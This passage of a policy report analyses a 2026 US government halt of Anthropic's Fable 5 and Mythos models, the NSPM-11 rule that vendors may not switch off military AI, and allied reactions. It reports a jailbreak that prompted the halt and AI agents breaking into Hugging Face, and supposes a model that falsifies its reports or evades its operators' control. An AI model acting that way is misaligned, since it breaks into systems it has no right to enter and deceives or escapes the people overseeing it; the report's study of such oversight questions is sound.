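David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the control. Sacks also said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials also called the control a last resort. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set.

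Semafor, citing unnamed sources, also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Neither the evidence nor its origin is known, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic's own publicity helped the government's case. The company had spent two months saying that this class of model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported security researcher Peter Girnus's remark that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

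Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the findings minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

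Those are the company's own tests, but some outside opinion supports them. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic says Commerce's testing center later agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

On the public evidence, this jailbreak looks minor. The broader worry about jailbreaks was better founded, since Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal one eventually. An official who has just heard about a bypass cannot easily tell whether it is harmless or the first sign of something worse, so it may be sensible to halt first and investigate afterward. The government also had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for,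 how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find.

The dispute is also relevant to the claim that a government dependent on a provider must rely on that provider's account of its own model. Amazon, which had the staff to test Fable 5 and the standing to reach a cabinet secretary in a day, gave the government a competing account. This made it easier for the government to act but did little to help officials judge the model, because they had to choose between two companies' interpretations of the same report.

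More than 125 security executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter on June 14. The signatories, who included former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos and cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a risk that justified it (Fortune, 2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that attackers, unlike defenders, do not obey policy. According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, some of the signatories had warned about Mythos in April. These positions are compatible, because someone who thinks a tool is dangerous may want defenders to have it first.

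### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls normally begin with a published rule that lists the controlled items, and companies can comment on it before it takes effect. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's export bureau instead privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies at once, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes following them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

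Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, since the order applied to Britons and Canadians as much as to anyone in China.

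Lawyers mainly question whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

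The department could answer that access can amount to a transfer because it allows distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs. Yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of extraction alone does not seem to make access an export.

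Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information if they help people build cyberattack tools. But that reasoning would justify a ban on all foreign use, whatever users ask, only if the safeguards were inadequate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

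Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic publicly called the order unjustified but complied the same evening. Defiance would have been very risky because the company faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an emergency that lasts days, prompt compliance may be all a government needs. But a company with less to lose might go to court that night, and without a statute written for recalling AI models, a court could end the halt within days.

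### The staged return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, but talks stalled two days later. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible today. The department then restored access in stages.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | General public | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies |
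| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | General public, with an added classifier | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick attached a list of approved organizations to his June 26 letter and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) puts the number of organizations at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5.

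The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the version with more. This makes sense if the danger is misuse, because a vetted power company is unlikely to attack anyone. It would make much less sense if the model itself were the danger, as with an AI agent that evaded its operators' control. Like the Pentagon's exemptions, the exceptions went to the users who could argue most strongly that they needed the model, and such exceptions would carry the same danger in a halt over an unsafe model.

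On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials early access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

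Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often.

### What customers lost

There is no public estimate of the financial losses. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts people who could use the model, not those who relied on it. At launch, AWS was still extending access to its customers gradually, so some had not yet received the model when it went offline.

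Most users could switch to Opus 4.8, the model that already answered Fable 5's blocked requests. GitHub kept Opus 4.8 and two other Claude models running in Copilot throughout. In the cost formula, the substitution time was close to zero for ordinary work, but users still lost some quality. They lost more on long, complicated projects, where Fable 5 had its biggest lead, so the halt would have affected a company partway through one much more than someone drafting emails. The payments company Stripe had reported that Fable 5 updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

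Security teams had the most reason to complain. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses before attackers had comparable tools. Two weeks without it could matter if an attacker found a flaw first, though there is no public report of an attack that Mythos would have prevented. The loss may also have been smaller than it sounded, because Anthropic said no other models were affected. Mythos Preview should therefore have remained available, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 only comparable to that model or somewhat stronger.

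It was uncertain whether customers would be compensated. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that contracts usually offer credits for short outages and a right to terminate after long ones, and the 18-day outage fell between the two. Customers had reason to wait instead of rebuilding their software, since prediction markets in mid-June gave Fable 5 about a 70 percent chance of returning before July.

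The Japanese technology company Classmethod had the model working again on Amazon's cloud on July 1, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The stricter filtering that ended the halt made the model more restrictive, and for some customers this was the halt's lasting effect. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found basic biology questions blocked and coding more limited.

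This case was only a light test of dependence, because an organization cannot dismiss its experts or forget how to do a job in three days. The officials who sent the letter did not have to worry that benefit payments would stop or that hospitals would lose their scheduling systems. The case therefore cannot show whether they would still have sent it if organizations had relied on Fable 5 for two years and had no older model to fall back on.

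### One letter to one company

The June order shows how concentration can help a government that has decided to stop a model. The government has to reach everyone who runs the model, get them to obey, and check that they have. All of this is easier when one company controls the model.

Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the Commerce Department did not need an inventory like the one the Air Force was still requesting from its contractors in July. Anthropic itself passed the order on to the cloud companies. The resulting halt, which Rozenshtein called "a global kill switch", reached users in countries where American officials have no authority.

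Anthropic was likely to obey the order because it is a large American company. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and its offices, executives and planned share sale were all within reach of the US government. A small developer with few assets might risk ignoring an order, and an anonymous group might never receive one. Compliance was easy to check because anyone with an account could see that the models were unavailable. Because one company controlled the models, the department could also restore Mythos 5 to a list of organizations and leave everyone else without it. That would be impossible if each organization held its own copy.

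A halt that needs every company's cooperation becomes less reliable with each company added. Suppose several companies offer equally dangerous models, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying with an order within a day, independently of the others. The chance of a complete halt is 95 percent with one company, about 86 percent with three, and about 36 percent with 20. These figures are invented, and real companies' choices would not be independent, because they would watch one another and the penalties.

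Concentration at the frontier can also make a halt more effective. If only one company has a model with a certain dangerous ability, stopping that company removes the ability from the market. The government saw Mythos this way. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Because there were so few companies at the frontier, officials could deal with them one at a time.

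The argument has merit, but it applies mainly to the United States. The same switch gave allied governments reason for alarm because someone else controlled it.

### Models a letter cannot recall

Stopping one model does not stop people from doing the same work with another. Attackers who lost Fable 5 could use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which, if Anthropic's tests were right, would have worked as well for the tasks in Amazon's report. The department could have sent letters about those models too, but that approach would not have stopped the use of Kimi K2.7. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot, is known for open-weight models, and an order to a developer does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

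This limit matters less while the withdrawn model is far ahead of the alternatives, but such leads may be short. In mid-July Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions. The software developer Simon Willison thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Kimi 3, had made the plan untenable (*Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026). This is one developer's interpretation of a pricing decision, not a measurement of the models' abilities, but it suggests that five weeks after its release Fable 5 had rivals many customers would accept. A government that halted one model for its unique abilities might soon have to halt several.

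Using the power to halt AI models may also encourage customers to move beyond its reach. The consulting firm Forrester advised companies to test fallback models in advance and list every process that depends on a particular model, which would make the next halt less disruptive. But Forrester's *Total Recall* also suggested running models locally and finding back-up providers in other regions. If many customers follow that advice, a future letter will stop less of the world's AI use than the June letter did. A government can limit this effect by using the power rarely and explaining its reasons, but the secret letter to Anthropic did little toward either.

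### Stopping one developer barely slows the field

The June order halted use of the two models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people worried about existential risk might still welcome the order for slowing AI development. It probably did little to slow it. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost a useful tool for two weeks, and other companies carried on as before.

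Anthropic's decision to delay a training run was a better test of what one company's restraint can do. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

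That is a forecast from a model and nobody can check it yet, but the small size of the effect is plausible. If several developers are close together, delaying one of them postpones the dangerous capability only if that developer would have reached it first, and only until the next one reaches it. Suppose three companies are equally likely to be first, and the runner-up is always nine days behind. Delaying one company by six weeks, or even six months, then postpones the capability by nine days in one case out of three and not at all in the others, an average of three days.

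If all three companies stopped for six weeks, the postponement would be the full six weeks, unless a fourth company was close behind. Concentration helps here too, since a government would need to stop only three companies. But the Commerce Department cannot order a laboratory in China to stop training, so the United States could slow the field this way only while its companies were ahead.

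## The US rule that vendors may not switch off military AI

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security agencies how to buy and use AI. It was meant to stop any company from withdrawing an AI system the military depends on. A week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The two decisions are consistent because in both the government wanted to decide when a model stops.

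The memorandum makes it easier for agencies to drop any one company. But it pushes agencies to use frontier models faster and more widely, and it removes vendors' power to stop a system they have found to be dangerous.

### What the memorandum requires

NSPM-11 doesn't name any company, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic clearly prompted its rules on vendors. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, saw "no other interpretation", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House blames President Biden's AI memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". This is only partly fair, because the Pentagon signed its large agreement with Anthropic in 2025, under Trump.

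To reduce dependence on a single provider, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Agencies can also adapt open-source models, or build their own where no commercial product is suitable.

A no-disable clause is a contract term that forbids a vendor from switching off or altering a fielded AI system without government approval. NSPM-11 goes further, telling agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. On a strict reading, the approval exception covers only material changes, so a vendor could not hold an off switch even with permission. The fact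 sheet applies the exception to disabling as well, which is probably what officials intended.

The word "capability" matters because a provider that runs a model in its own data centers can always cut a customer off. To remove that capability, the government or a contractor has to run its own copy of the model, as happened with Claude on the classified networks. The memorandum also lets agencies rely on "contractual clauses", but these can only penalize a shutdown, not make it impossible.

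Much therefore depends on contract wording that agencies had not yet written as of June. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government would have to put the policy into effect contract by contract. The Pentagon issued standard language for AI purchases on October 20, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that this language carries out a separate order, which requires models to be truthful and politically neutral.

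NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year where national security requires it, such as for urgent operations or other mission-critical work, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text does not specify whether the agency can renew the waiver.

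Breaking Defense linked the waiver to the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos. If that is right, the threat of termination is weakest against the companies that are hardest for the government to replace.

### The deadlines

The memorandum set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on September 3 and October 3. These are the ones that matter most for a halt:

| Due in 2026 | Who has to act | What they have to produce |
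|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Defense Department | An updated directive on autonomous weapons |
| September 3 | White House budget office and the committee that sets security rules for national security systems | A policy for governing AI in those systems |
| September 3 | Not specified | A classified annex |
| September 3 | White House science adviser and budget director | A plan for more computing power and an AI test range |
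| October 3 | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Purchasing procedures for taking on models from several vendors |
| October 3 | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | A joint strategy for managing AI risks |
| October 3 | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Standard methods for testing AI systems |

The weapons directive, 3000.09, has attracted the most attention. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after it was due. The delay could mean officials are attempting a sweeping rewrite, or only that the work is behind schedule.

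Outsiders can learn much less about the other deadlines. The annex is secret, and White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before any publication. Purchasing has moved toward several vendors, since military users of Maven had both ChatGPT and Grok by September. But the memorandum can be only part of the cause, because the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May.

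### More vendors and more AI

The Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude in early June, so the eight agreements do not mean it has eight working substitutes. Once several models have passed those tests, though, officials can drop one vendor easily and refuse terms they dislike. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the approach as a hedge that keeps any one company from becoming a choke point (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

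None of this helps if all frontier models are halted. That situation requires a fallback that does not depend on AI, and NSPM-11 does not call for one. It defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but its published instructions never use the term. The classified annex may use it.

Having several vendors could even make a general halt harder. An agency that might lose its only model has a good reason to keep its old procedure and some staff who can follow it. With three or four models available, spending on that backup looks wasteful. Officials may also give AI tasks that they would never have entrusted to a single supplier. There is no direct evidence yet that agencies behave this way, but NSPM-11 encourages it by calling for both more vendors and faster adoption.

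The Pentagon is using AI for more of its work. It has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Its procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). A month later, it announced a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

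These are signs of growing use, not necessarily of dependence. The Pentagon can cancel a trial, and its programmers can still write code without a model for now. The classification trial could lead to dependence because officials started it to escape procedures they considered dysfunctional. If they dismantle the old system once the new one works, they will have nothing to go back to. Nguyen already describes AI as something the United States "cannot easily walk away from".

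### Who decides that a military model is dangerous?

The government's case for the no-disable clause is that people in combat must be able to rely on their equipment. If a model that summarizes drone footage stops in the middle of an operation, soldiers could die, and the executive who stopped it would not answer to voters or to a military commander. An enemy could also try to hijack a remote off switch, and the memorandum mentions adversaries as well as companies. The argument seems convincing for ordinary military operations.

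The published criticism is mostly about trust and law. Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, supports making commanders accountable for how they use AI. But he argues this works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to set the limits. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

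The clause also matters if a model turns out to be unsafe. The provider may well find out first, because it knows the model best and sees how it behaves for other customers. If its engineers discover that a model sometimes falsifies the reports it writes, they can immediately withdraw it from commercial customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the military uses the same model, they have to ask before withdrawing it there. Even a repair might need approval, since it could count as a material change.

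NSPM-11 does not require the vendor to report the danger or the government to answer within a set time, and it does not name the official who decides. The contract is normally with the agency that uses the system, so the decision would probably be made by people whose work would suffer if the system were switched off. They might weigh the risk fairly, but they would have a strong reason to hope the vendor was exaggerating.

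This loss is limited, because a vendor can still warn the government, and the government can still switch off its own copy. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nguyen takes this to mean that an agency must be able to cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong. The clause would have changed nothing for the copies of Claude on the classified networks, because Anthropic already had no way to shut them down. It changes more for models that the provider hosts. A single emergency shutdown would hardly count as a repeated pattern of conduct, although it could still breach the contract.

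Vendors may also be a weaker safeguard than this scenario suggests. A company loses money and goodwill when it cuts off a customer, so it too has a reason to play down a problem. The best argument for letting vendors keep some power to stop a model is that two organizations with different interests are less likely to both ignore a danger.

Because vendors may not switch off military AI, more depends on how well the Pentagon monitors its own systems. For a report published in October, the audit office GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six of the ten told GAO that their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. As of February, the division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines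 for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

An official who does not know whether a system will have a monitor is poorly placed to notice that it should stop. However, the sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. A system may also have a monitor that the official does not know about. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations, which include dealing with the staff shortage, but NPR reported that it had not carried them out by October 22.

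In a January speech, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm done by AI that does not quite do what people intend. Under the no-disable clause, a vendor with a safety concern would be raising it with the department he leads.

### Rules and models for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies mostly buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which published a proposed contract clause for AI in June. Companies and trade groups filed more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They mainly complained that the clause holds the wrong company responsible for a model.

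Nvidia pointed out that the clause passes obligations down to a model's developer. The developer of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and no way to comply, so Nvidia expected the rule to exclude such models from federal contracts. Palantir objected that a company offering other firms' models on its platform would be responsible for systems it does not control, and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule.

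Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and Palantir sells the platform. Nvidia's objection still matters, because a rule that excluded open-weight models would leave agencies more reliant on a few closed providers. An open-weight model is the only kind of substitute that no provider can take back. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models protect customers from lock-in to one provider. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, also signed it.

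Open-weight models would help an agency less in a general halt, because an order against all frontier models could also cover them. An agency that ran its own copy would then have to switch it off itself. The comments also suggest that in any halt, officials may lose time working out whom to contact if the companies in a supply chain cannot agree on who is responsible for a model.

New models reach civilian agencies far faster than they reach classified networks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and federal customers could use it the next day, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Those customers got the model through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had passed FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, in April. FedRAMP clears the service rather than each model in it, so the existing clearance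 covered GPT-5.6.

This helps an agency that needs a replacement quickly, if the second vendor's service is already cleared. It also means that officials would not use FedRAMP to stop a dangerous new model. The government had another opportunity to stop GPT-5.6, because it tested the model for weeks before the public release. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that a government able to delay a launch can also stop one.

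In July, OpenAI agents running on several models, including one version of GPT-5.6, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On July 23, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of any company that handled security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". But around the same time, the health department made several GPT-5.6 models available to all its staff, and agencies still had access in August.

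In September the GSA announced a discount agreement with OpenAI. According to the GSA, federal, state, local and tribal governments can use ChatGPT models at half price, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI says the agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028.

When the break-in became known, agencies had used GPT-5.6 for only a few weeks and could have gone back to GPT-5.5 or to another company's model. Their continued use of it is therefore not evidence that the government could no longer do without OpenAI. Officials probably saw the break-in as a failure of OpenAI's testing rather than a danger in the chatbot their employees were using. Still, the episode shows that the government can keep using a model without interruption after a serious incident involving it, even when the official in charge of security clearances is angry.

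The discount could matter more for dependence in the long run, because 27 months at half price is long enough for an agency to build a good deal of work around ChatGPT. There is no minimum purchase, so the agency can still stop using it at any time without owing anything.

### Fewer people to take the work back

Agencies can cope with a halt in AI use more easily if people can take over the work, but federal agencies have been losing staff for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Defense Department had more than 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025, according to GAO, and lost 78,000 of them that year through resignations, layoffs and a hiring freeze (Defense One, 2026). Officials told GAO that the reductions had some benefits, such as a better organized workforce, but also strained capacity (MeriTalk).

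GAO also found that the department had not consistently analyzed the effects of these cuts, so the department may not know which tasks it could still do by hand. An official deciding whether to halt an AI system would have to guess how long it would take to replace, and might learn only after the halt that the one person who understood a system had taken the resignation offer.

In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that staff cuts had made keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks "untenable": "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back.

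Rojas's conditions were that agents have as few privileges as possible and run without a person only on well-analyzed networks with continuous monitoring. He also called for regulation of AI, citing railroads and nuclear power as good precedents. Those conditions would limit the harm a faulty agent could do, but they would not ensure that anyone could take over its work if the government switched it off.

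His remarks suggest that dependence can begin with staff leaving and AI taking over their work, whereas the usual argument is that people rely on AI and then lose their skills. Such an agency may depend on a model from the day it is installed, because nobody who did the job before is left. Unlike most users of Fable 5 in June, it could be badly hurt by losing a model it had only just received.

Rojas was one official giving his opinion, and others at the same event disagreed or described much lighter use. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favored keeping people in the loop. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves staff about two hours a week. A department could lose that 5 percent of a 40-hour week for a month without much trouble.

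## Countries that depend on a provider under another government's control

The US government could stop Fable 5 for the whole world because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no such power over the frontier models they use. They can block a foreign model on their own territory, but this hurts their own economy, and the provider keeps running and improving the model elsewhere. The US government can also cut off their access without warning.

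### What a customer government can stop

A state that buys AI from a foreign provider does not regulate that provider, as the essayist okhodjaev points out in an analysis for institutions in Central Asia. The state's options depend partly on whether it rents the model or holds a copy.

| What the government wants to do | Provider's home government | Government that rents the model from abroad | Government with its own open-weight copy |
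|---|---|---|---|
| Stop use at home | Can order the provider to stop | Can order the provider or internet companies to block it | Can switch off its own copy, but may not find private ones |
| Stop use abroad | Can do so for models on the provider's servers | Cannot | Cannot |
| Stop development | Can order the provider to stop, if the law allows | Cannot | Cannot |
| Keep the model when another government wants it off | Can | Cannot, if that government controls the provider | Can, as long as its chips work |

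Even the European Union, whose AI law lets it restrict a general-purpose model across 27 countries, cannot stop an American company from training a new one in the United States. AI depends on equipment and parts from many countries, as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge stresses, so a few states have some indirect influence on its development. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would slow training over several years but would not stop a model already in service.

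A national block also reduces the risk less than a worldwide one. In the invented example from earlier, an unprepared government would order a 14-day halt if it put the chance of the accident above 17 percent, assuming the halt was certain to prevent the accident. If the accident is a cyberattack that criminals could launch just as well with the model running abroad, and a national block removes only a fifth of the danger, that threshold rises to 85 percent. For a government with a fallback that doesn't depend on AI, the threshold rises from 3.8 percent to 19 percent.

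The case for a national block is much stronger when the danger is to the model's users, because blocking their access removes most of that danger. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 addressed this kind of danger.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a recent leak of users' data and objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day. It restored access on April 28, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

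Italy's block on ChatGPT shows that a national regulator can get a foreign provider to halt use quickly, at least if the provider wants to return to the market. It provides little evidence about dependence, because ChatGPT was four months old and it is unlikely that any Italian ministry needed it to function. Even so, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate. The Garante, the regulator that issued it, is independent of the cabinet, so it did not need his agreement.

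The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tried to measure how the ChatGPT block affected programmers by comparing Italian users of GitHub with users elsewhere in Europe. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose at the same time. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

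Both results are consistent with people having only begun to use the tool. Evasion may also partly explain the quick recovery in the first paper, since a freelance programmer can disguise his location. It would not help a government much, because a ministry can hardly evade its own country's regulator.

Italy found it harder to restrict DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. The company told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block anyway, but this could not stop Italians from running their own copies of DeepSeek's open-weight model.

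### The prosecutor's email

The opposite risk, that a foreign government cuts off a service, became a pressing concern in Europe because of a case involving the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

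Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped providing services to the court. The company acknowledged that Khan himself had been disconnected after discussions with the court. That leaves it unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step.

On either account the direct effect was small, since one official changed his email provider and the court kept its systems. But the incident strongly affected how Europeans thought about American software. By October 2025 the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source German package. In a House of Commons debate on March 10, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a British MP suggested defining sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off". The MP then cited the court as an institution that had lost its Microsoft systems, which goes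 beyond the known facts.

The dispute is fair evidence that US sanctions can affect a foreign institution through its software supplier, but weak evidence that the US would cut off a whole allied government. Email is also much easier to replace than an AI model built into years of work.

### How allies answered the June order

The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further than the sanctions on Khan because it covered every foreign national. The European Commission began assessing the effect on European users that weekend. It warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. Two days later, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and a trusted partner.

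Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Ireland on June 14 that the situation was "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models", according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong for countries not to "build out and diversify". Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, also compared the danger to the links between banks that had spread losses then. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reported that he called it "model risk".

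The comparison is useful but loose. In 2008 banks owed one another money, so one bank's failure damaged the next. The risk for companies that use the same AI model is mainly a shared one, because they would all lose it on the same day even if they owed each other nothing. Carney's remedy also has a limit that matters a lot for a country like Canada. Using three American providers is a hedge against trouble at one company, but all three are under the same government.

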